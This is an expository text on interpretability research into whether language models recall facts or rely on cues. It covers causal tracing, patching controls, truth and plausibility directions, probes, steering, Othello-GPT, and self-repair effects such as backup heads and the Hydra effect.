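A model may recall a fact through several mechanisms, although a sharp peak also suggests that it looks up the answer in one place. For a small set of known facts, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several simple mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer, although none is sufficient by itself.

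For example, suppose that when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one mechanism raises the scores of words connected with the tower and another raises the scores of cities.

| Mechanism | Paris | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words connected with the tower | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cities | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

"Paris" ties with "France" without the second mechanism and with "Rome" without the first. Neither mechanism contains the complete fact, but their sum gives the right answer.

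Such a sum can include a contribution from a proxy. Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" both because it has learned about her and because her name sounds Swedish. If each contributes 2 and "Sweden" needs more than 1 to win, either would be enough alone. If it needs more than 3, both are necessary. In either case, there is no simple yes or no answer to whether she was the reason the model chose "Sweden". But an experimenter who can remove the name's contribution can test whether the model would still choose it.

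### Recall and guesswork

The Lindgren example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, in which Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies treated every correct completion as recall. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, taken from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact collection.

To check for cues in a prompt, they replaced the subject with a pronoun. If "He was born in" leads to the same answer as the original prompt, the model may not need the name. To check for cues in a person's name, they asked the model to complete a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:". They marked an answer as suspect if it was among the ten most likely completions. By these tests, 510 of the 1,209 answers might have come from a cue: 335 from the wording of the prompt, 155 from a person's name and 20 from both.

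They also looked up how often people had viewed each subject's Wikipedia page in 2019, since models tend to memorise facts about popular subjects. About 365 of the subjects had fewer than 1,000 views, and the model had probably not memorised much about them. Only about 478 of the 1,209 facts passed both the popularity and the cue tests. Some of the answers to these may still have been lucky guesses, because the collection has only one prompt for each fact and the researchers could not test whether the answer would change with the wording.

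Some of the prompts gave the answer away. For 22 of the facts, adding noise to the subject's name made the correct answer more likely. The model always completed prompts about a person's religious affiliation with "Islam", and a prompt that mentions the field of "quantum" suggests "physics" even without a person's name. Eight prompts contained the word "not", so "French" was marked correct for a sentence about the language that Louis Bonaparte did not use. A low total effect is therefore a useful warning that the answer hardly depends on the subject, which leaves little recall for a trace to find.

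Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most likely completions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.

| Set | How they chose the examples | Where restoring a state had most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subjects, with correct and confident answers and no detected cue | Middle MLP layers at the last token of the name |
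| Rule of thumb | Invented subjects, with confident answers and one detected cue | No single place |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects, with answers that appeared for only one paraphrase | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |

The invented subjects are a good control for recall, because a model can't have memorised anything about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan and Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada. The name explains the first answer, and the wording of the prompt apparently explains the second, since the model also predicts Canada when a pronoun replaces the name.

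When the researchers mixed roughly equal parts of the three sets that involve facts, the average trace again peaked at the last token of the name, although two thirds of the examples did not show this peak by themselves. An average trace can therefore look like recall even when the model produced most of the answers in another way.

They also trained a small classifier to tell the four sets apart from the traces alone. It was right in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly identified 180 of 250 cases of exact recall but also misclassified 28 of 250 rule-of-thumb cases as exact recall. The traces do differ between the sets, but the classifier is too unreliable to be used to determine how the model reached a particular answer.

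The recall set consists of popular subjects that exist and the rule-of-thumb set of subjects that don't, so the traces might also reflect how familiar the name is, and not only how the model reached its answers. Neither set includes cases where a model has read a great deal about, say, a Swedish author but still gets her birthplace from her name. The researchers also found that traces changed with the probability of the answer, even within a set.

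The filters also miss some cues. The examples of exact recall in GPT-2 XL include the fact that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname, and the fact that Shibuya-kei, a style of music, comes from Japan. Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, but the filter for names covers only people. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some cases through and that they can show only that the model might have used a cue.

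GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. A current model has presumably memorised more facts, which could reduce the share of its correct answers that come from cues. It has presumably also learned more cues, and an accuracy score would look the same in both cases.

### Separating the fact from the cue

Some of the original traces already suggested that the model relied on cues. Meng and colleagues show a few cases in which the last token of the name did not matter most. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the state at "Windows" mattered most. When it named the place where Madame de Montesson died, the answer seemed to depend mainly on "Madame".

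Both traces found a state from which the correct answer could be recovered, but one cue was better than the other. Someone who knows that Microsoft makes Windows has strong grounds to conclude that it also makes Windows Media Player, and Goldman could accept this as knowledge by inference if the person's reasoning retraced the right causal links. The title "Madame" suggests France, but many women with that title died elsewhere. The size and position of an indirect effect do not show whether the cue was a good reason for the answer.

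The same uncertainty arises when a trace shows the usual peak. Suppose that the model correctly completes "Giulia Rossi was born in" with "Italy", that adding noise to her name removes the answer, and that restoring the state at "Rossi" brings it back. The state might record that she was born in Italy, or merely that her name is Italian. The noise removes both kinds of information and the restoration returns both, so the experiment has the same result either way. Repeating it for a thousand people whose names are typical of their countries of birth would make the result more precise without settling the question.

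An experimenter can determine whether a model uses the fact of a person's birthplace or only a cue from their name by choosing people whose names suggest the wrong country. Rudyard Kipling, for example, had an English name but was born in India. The experimenter could take the prompt "Johann Wolfgang von Goethe was born in the country of", which the model should complete with "Germany", and replace the state at the last token of Goethe's name with the corresponding state from a run on someone like Kipling.

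| Source of the copied state | Expected answer if the state carries the kind of name | Expected answer if it carries the birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | England | England |
| Rudyard Kipling | England | India |
| An invented English name | England | Germany, or no clear answer |

The Dickens patch is the usual kind of experiment, and both explanations predict the same result for it. The other two patches can distinguish the explanations. The Kipling patch is not enough on its own, because Kipling was British and a state that carried his nationality would also lead to "England". But if the invented name has the same effect, the kind of name is sufficient to produce the answer.

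Even if patching in Kipling's state makes the model answer "India", the state may only identify him, and later layers may retrieve his birthplace. The experimenter could check this by repeating the patch with the later MLP layers frozen at that token, as Meng and colleagues did. If the model still answers "India", the state probably already carried information about his birthplace.

Kipling's case shows that the network can use a birthplace when the name points elsewhere, but the name alone might have produced the answer for Dickens. The experimenter must therefore test that answer too, and can do so by copying the invented name's state into the Dickens run. If the answer changes, it depended on something about Dickens beyond the kind of name he had. If it stays "England", that kind of name could have produced it alone, and the stored fact may or may not have contributed.

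Another control checks that a patch has no effect when it should have none. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, studied how ALBERT, an older language model, interprets pronouns. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Exchanging the states at "successful" and "available" in early layers greatly shifted the model's choice. The researchers then exchanged the states of words with similar meanings, such as "available" and "accessible", and found no significant effect, so the first result was not just a response to any change of word.

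For facts about people, the equivalent is two names for one person. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, so if a state encodes his birthplace, swapping it between prompts that use the two names should not change the answer. Swapping a state that encodes the sound of the name could change it. Yamakoshi and colleagues added a condition in which grammar alone identified the right person, and found that the information took a different path through the network. A similar comparison for facts would trace the same subject through prompts that reveal the answer and prompts that do not.

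These controls still exchange a whole state, which holds many properties. Goethe and Kipling were both famous male writers, so a patch from one to the other keeps some properties the same, but it also changes nationality, language and century of birth. To show that the birthplace itself made the difference, an experimenter would have to change only the part of the state that carries it.

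## Changing features inside a model to tell truth from its correlates

If a property corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, an experimenter can change that property and leave the others alone. Researchers first found such directions in vectors for single words. Millière describes Word2Vec, a 2013 technique that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "walk" to "walked" is also parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". Adding a fixed vector therefore seems to change a word's gender or tense, whatever the word is.

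### Adding and erasing a direction

Let h be an activation and d a direction, both written as lists of numbers of the same length, with d scaled to length 1. The dot product h·d, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, measures how far h extends along d. Researchers change this reading in two ways:

Steering: h′ = h + αd

Erasure: h′ = h − (h·d)d

Steering raises the reading by α, and erasure sets it to zero.

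Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a network processes a statement and produces the activation h = (2, 1). Later layers read the statement's truth along the direction t = (1, 0) and its plausibility along p = (0.6, 0.8). The truth reading is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and the plausibility reading is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2, so the network treats the statement as both true and plausible.

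| Change | New state | Truth reading | Plausibility reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Erase t | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steer by −4 along t | (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| Steer by −5 along (0.8, −0.6) | (−2, 4) | −2 | 2 |

Because t and p are not perpendicular, steering along t also moves the state along p. Steering the truth reading from 2 to −2 takes the plausibility reading from 2 to −0.4, and if the network's answer then changes, the change in either reading could be responsible. In the last row, the experimenter avoids this problem by removing from t the part that lies along p, rescaling what is left to length 1, and steering along the resulting direction, which is perpendicular to p.

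Erasing a truth feature sets its reading to zero, but zero means "neither true nor false" only if the experimenter has first subtracted the average activation. Otherwise zero may be an extreme value, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it did when we ablated the grass in the cow classifier.

The simplest way to find a direction for truth is to average the activations for many true statements, average those for many false ones and subtract. The more common method, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups and uses the direction perpendicular to it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that this direction can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel another feature that overlaps with it. It may then classify statements well but work poorly for steering the model.

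### Crossing truth with plausibility

Plausibility is the most obvious proxy for truth in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that training rewards a model for predicting text, not directly for representing what is true. Plausible statements are mostly true, so a model that judged statements by how expected their words were would usually be right.

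To separate the two, an experimenter needs statements of four kinds:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| False | The city of Paris is not in France. | The city of Paris is in Australia. |

A statement is "plausible" here if the model gives its words a high probability. Marks and Tegmark report that after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. A model that labeled plausible statements as true would get the affirmative statements right and the negated ones wrong.

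The experimenter collects many statements of each kind and averages the activations within each cell. If TP stands for the average over true, plausible statements, FI for the average over false, implausible ones, and so on, the two candidate directions are

t = ½[(TP − FP) + (TI − FI)]

p = ½[(TP − TI) + (FP − FI)]

The experimenter then asks the model whether each statement is true, reverses one reading while holding the other fixed, and checks the answer.

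| Change | If the answer follows truth | If it follows plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse truth, hold plausibility | Answer switches | Answer stays |
| Reverse plausibility, hold truth | Answer stays | Answer switches |

We could say that a model's answers follow truth if the middle column describes what happens in all four cells. The test matters most for "The city of Paris is in France", because both features favour the answer "true" and either might be enough alone, just as Dickens's name and birthplace both pointed to England.

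The example has a weakness, because "not" appears in every case where truth and plausibility conflict. The experimenter should add statements where the two conflict in other ways, such as popular misconceptions, which are plausible but false without containing "not".

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Even a perfect truth direction would not represent the truth-maker, the fact that makes a statement true. "The city of Paris is in France" is true because of where Paris is, and a feature that means "this statement is true" does not record Paris's location. Experiments on a network that learned a board game have come closer to editing the network's representation of a truth-maker.

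In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. Its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

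The state of the board determines which moves are legal in Othello, but a network might instead rely on regularities in the lists of moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. As with any probe, this result isn't conclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe itself might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from the list of moves.

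Li and colleagues next edited the activations until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The average was higher without the edit because the network was predicting moves for the original board.

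Simple linear probes for black and white had failed in these experiments, and the probe that worked was itself a small neural network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With those labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75% with black and white. Steering was then enough to edit the model's representation of the board, with one vector added to the residual stream at every layer.

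| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | Li and colleagues' gradual adjustment | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, on a board that no legal game reaches | Li and colleagues' gradual adjustment | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues' added vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Nanda and colleagues' added vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares a prediction depended on. They changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were precisely those that made the move legal, and other squares almost always had smaller effects. This is close to what a causal condition on knowledge requires, because the prediction depended mainly on the parts of the board that made it true.

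The evidence is weaker for late moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found that the network had computed the legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly. This happened more often as the game went on. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be good enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several mechanisms. A correct late move might come from the board representation, from a shortcut or from both.

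Other networks seem to learn similar things. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that their board features were highly similar. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then reads the legal moves from it. Othello is still an unusually favourable case. The list of moves determines the board, so the input always contains enough to work out the truth-maker, and the experimenter can calculate the right answer for any edited position.

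### Directions for true and false

Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in ordinary language models, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. They first used activation patching to find where to look. Their prompt ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they copied in states from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". The copied states clearly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE" at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model stores its assessment of whether the statement is true at the end of the statement and its full stop.

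They then collected activations for simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negations of the first two kinds. Truth was positively correlated with the probability the model assigned to the text in the affirmative statements (0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words) and negatively correlated with it in the negated ones (−0.63 and −0.89). The statements thus covered all four cells of the two-by-two design, though unevenly. As a control, Marks and Tegmark added text that stated no facts and ended with either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

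In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements. Shared wording can't explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the comparisons, without activations, and it scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. Plausibility can't explain it either, because probes trained on the control text did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

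Having found that the models encoded more than plausibility, Marks and Tegmark steered along each direction to test whether it affected the answers. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to where the probe placed the average true one. Then they added it to the states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true statements, and asked for a verdict. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", they measured the effect on false statements as

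effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

For example, if D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises D to 0.4 for the false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model accepts the steered false statements as confidently as true ones.

| Training text for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
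|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions from the first two rows classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects in the smaller model differ greatly. A probe's accuracy therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether steering along its direction will work.

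The last row is awkward because steering with the direction for likely text had much of the effect of steering with the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline. They say the likely reason is that they steered only affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. They tested their probes on all four combinations of truth and plausibility, but their interventions covered only the two in which truth and plausibility agree. Repeating the steering on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'", which is false but plausible, would test whether the two directions have different effects.

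The measure also hides something. It reports an average shift in probability, so it doesn't reveal how many individual answers switched.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their direction might represent "commonly believed" or "verifiable" instead of "true". Even if the direction does represent "true", a statement's value along it could depend on a proxy, as it would if the model judged "Giulia Rossi was born in Italy" by the sound of her name.

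### Probes that learned something else

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed the same year that these probes failed on negated statements. A probe that had learned to detect whether two things are associated would fail this way, because Paris and France are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

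A formula that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 makes the problem precise. It describes the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τg + τπq

where μ is an average for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general. The direction q reverses with negation, and in the Paris examples the product τπ is 1 exactly when the statement is plausible, so q is the plausibility direction of the two-by-two design.

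A probe trained only on affirmative statements, where π is always 1, can't separate the two and learns g + q. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along g − q. The probe's response to that difference is proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If q is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If q and g have the same length, the probe can't tell true negated statements from false ones.

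Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between q and g changes from layer to layer. They trained probes on statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers g dominated and the probes handled negation well. Steering along the truth direction from an early layer would therefore mostly change plausibility.

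Poulis and colleagues think the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found reflect a stage in the computation rather than a fixed feature of the model, because Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that the failures with "not" depend more on the language model than on the type of probe. The two explanations are compatible, since models may differ in how early or how completely they separate truth from association. Marks and Tegmark saw such a difference between models of different sizes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements was reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, as it would be if the model represented which number was bigger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both kinds of statement.

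Some researchers have tried to find truth without labels. Contrast-consistent search (Burns et al., 2023) takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to 1 and are close to 0 or 1. A model's knowledge should have this structure, since exactly one statement in each pair is true. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features have this structure too.

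A probe could give "Paris is in France" 1 and "Paris is not in France" 0 because the pair concerns a European city, and give "Tokyo is in Japan" 0 and "Tokyo is not in Japan" 1 because that pair doesn't. The probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and are all extreme, so the probe meets the requirements perfectly, even though it is sorting pairs by continent. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which unsupervised methods picked out some other prominent feature of the activations instead of knowledge. They expect later methods of this kind to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

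### Whether truth directions survive rewording

Later studies have tested truth directions on text unlike the text used to find them. *How High Is 0.6?* reports a weakness in Marks and Tegmark's results. A probe trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" scored only 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the largest. A probe for "the first number is bigger" would score near 0 on this test, and the classifier given only the words scored exactly 0.

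*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the statements in several ways and compared the loss in the probes' accuracy with the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy fell steeply as perplexity rose, while Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Google, showed little or no trend. Negating the statements changed neither their perplexity nor the probes' accuracy, in contrast to the earlier failures with "not". Accuracy would be expected to fall on strange text if the probes were partly detecting plausibility, but also if the models had more difficulty understanding the altered statements. A probe's accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

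Poulis and colleagues changed the text around a statement but not the statement itself. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they found for the statement alone. A direction learned from bare statements may therefore not be the one that matters when someone asks the model whether a statement is correct. But adding the question sometimes helped, and probes trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 then transferred perfectly to the simple facts.

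Probes also failed on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same kind of claim about two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that was not captured by the first probe's direction. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The study did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it provides little evidence about what those answers depended on.

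Larger models may have more stable directions. *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger and colleagues' formula to extract one general direction from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and it separated true from false statements perfectly for both affirmative and negated sentences. The same direction, unchanged, had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements when applied to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. It was less reliable for classifying single statements. At a threshold that 1% of false statements passed, typically only half of the true ones passed.

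### Removing a cue on purpose

An experimenter who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this directly by removing the cue and checking whether the model still answers correctly. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used in 2021 to erase parts of speech, the experimenter trains a linear probe for a property, erases the probe's direction, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe can find the property. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, note that when Elazar and colleagues erased a property from the early layers of BERT, an older language model, the later layers often recovered it, probably because the network also encoded the property in a form that linear probes can't detect. So if a model still answers correctly after erasure, it may not have needed the property, or the erasure may have been incomplete.

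Davies and colleagues replace erasure with a targeted change. They train a small neural network as a probe for a property, and then alter the activation just enough to change the probe's verdict, with a limit on how far each number may move. They call their framework CALM and use it to measure what they call competence. For each task, they distinguish the properties that determine the right answer from those that don't. They change the model's representation of each property and compare its predictions with those of a causal model of the task:

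competence = average of S(model's answers after the change, causal model's answers after the same change)

where S measures how similar the two sets of answers are, from 0 to 1. The model should change its answer when the relevant property changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does.

They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on 14 relations between words. In one task, the models had to fill the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". The answer is "device", and the relevant relation is that a laser is a kind of device. The other 13 relations, such as being part of something, counted as irrelevant.

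| Model | Accuracy | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.3099 | 0.381 |
| RoBERTa | 0.3094 | 0.334 |
| Model whose answers change after every intervention | – | 0.071 |

The two models were almost equally accurate, but BERT scored higher on competence in 12 of the 14 tasks. Where one model was more competent, it also tended to be more accurate, but with only 14 tasks this relationship was uncertain (correlation 0.508, p = 0.064). Davies and colleagues assume that all 13 other relations are equally irrelevant to a task, which they admit isn't quite true. The competence score is also an average over many answers, so it can't show whether a model used the right relation to reach any particular correct answer.

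Marks and colleagues, whose features for numbered lists Mueller re-examined, also used features to remove a known proxy in the same 2024 work. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training biographies every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and the classifier relied heavily on gender. Using a method called SHIFT, they listed the sparse autoencoder features that influenced the classifier, judged by inspection which ones concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then became much better at identifying the profession in biographies where both professions included men and women.

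The balanced biographies form a two-by-two design, with profession as the truth-relevant feature and gender as the proxy. SHIFT needs these biographies only to check the result, because a person chooses which features to remove by looking at what they respond to. This helps when nobody has examples that separate the proxy from the truth, but the method then depends on that person recognising the proxy. A feature that responds to an unfamiliar cue might be as easy to overlook as the cues in the dog-breed study.

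### Side effects and strange states

Any of these edits may change features other than its target. In the two-dimensional example, erasing truth lowered the plausibility reading from 2 to 0.8 because the two directions overlapped. Moving perpendicular to plausibility avoided this, but experimenters can protect only the features they have thought of. Many researchers also suspect that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, in which case some of the feature directions must overlap.

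Experimenters can at least measure the damage an edit does by reading other properties from the activation before and after it, and by comparing the edit with one of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit disturbs the answer just as much, the result is not evidence about truth. Davies and colleagues limit the size of their edits for this reason, but a small edit may leave enough of the property for the network to use.

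Like the noise in causal tracing, an edit may also put a network into a state that it would never enter by itself. Othello-GPT offers the best evidence that this need not invalidate the experiment. Half of Li and colleagues' test cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and after the edit the network made even fewer errors on these than on ordinary boards. It applied the rules to positions that could not have occurred in its training. But Othello-GPT represents the board square by square, so an impossible board may be an unfamiliar combination of familiar readings. Pushing a truth reading far beyond its usual range instead produces an unfamiliar reading, which is a good reason to scale the edit to the normal distance between true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark did.

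Comparing the steered input with an ordinary one can also help. If steering "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'goat'" towards truth affects later layers in much the same way as replacing "goat" with "meat", the edited state is probably close to one the model enters without steering. The effects should not match completely, because the replacement also changes what the sentence says "carne" means.

Networks can also undo an edit. When Li and colleagues flipped one disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board at the fifth layer, a probe at the next layer showed the disc back in its original colour, apparently because later computation used earlier information that the edit had not changed. They had to repeat the change at every remaining layer to make it last. If they had edited one layer and looked only at the predicted moves, they might have concluded that the network did not use its representation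 of the board.

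## Removing components when other components can take over

Othello-GPT restored an edited disc at the next layer. When an experimenter removes a component, later components may similarly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. A network may also have had two routes to the answer before the removal, one based on the truth and one on a proxy. In either case, the experimenter can remove something important and see no change in the answer.

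### Two routes to one answer

Suppose that a network completes "Charles Dickens was born in" with "England". One route recalls his birthplace, and T is 1 if that route is on and 0 if the experimenter has removed it. The other route goes by the sound of his name, and P is 1 or 0 in the same way. The score is the logit difference between "England" and the next most likely country:

score = max(4T, 4P) − 2

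The max function takes the larger of its two inputs, so the second route adds nothing to the first.

| T | P | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | England |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | England |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | England |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | another country |

Removing either route leaves the score at 2, as it did in the invented Eiffel Tower network, although here both routes are active from the start. Removing both lowers the score by 4 and changes the answer. This shows that the routes matter together, but the researcher still needs the single removals to see how they combine. Two other networks would give the same scores as this one when both routes are on and when both are off:

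| Score | Fall without T | Fall without P | Fall without both | Joint fall minus the sum of the single falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(4T, 4P) − 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2T + 2P − 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| min(4T, 4P) − 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

In the last column, a positive number means one route can substitute for the other, zero means their contributions add up, and a negative number means each depends on the other.

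The result also depends on the order of removal. If the researcher removes the name route from the first network and then removes recall, the whole fall of 4 comes at the second step, and recall looks like the only cause. In the opposite order, the name looks like the only cause. An automated search that removes components one after another would therefore attribute the fall to whichever route it removed last.

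### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues (2022) found a real case of one component taking over for another while studying a much simpler task than recalling facts. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces the computation backwards from the logits to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to stop the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

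When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. They also found negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and speculated that these help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The backup heads copy the same name from the same sentence, so their takeover does not cast doubt on the model's reasons for answering "Mary". Redundancy makes it harder to decide whether a model knows the answer only when the two routes rely on different features, as with Dickens's birthplace and his name.

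### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in the recall of facts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each layer, they compared two measures of its importance to the model's most likely answer. The first was the layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

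They expected the logit to fall by at least the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they would have read from it. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off. The later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

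McGrath and colleagues used two small models to show why removal alone can't tell these changes apart. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is the component that the experimenter removes and f is a later one. In the erasure model, f is always −x. In the self-repair model, f is 0 as long as x has its usual value and takes over that value when x is missing. If x is normally 3, the results are:

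| Model | x | f | y | y after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing x does not change y in either model, although x had no influence on the output in the first model and produced the whole output in the second.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would reward networks that can cope without it, but they call this a conjecture.

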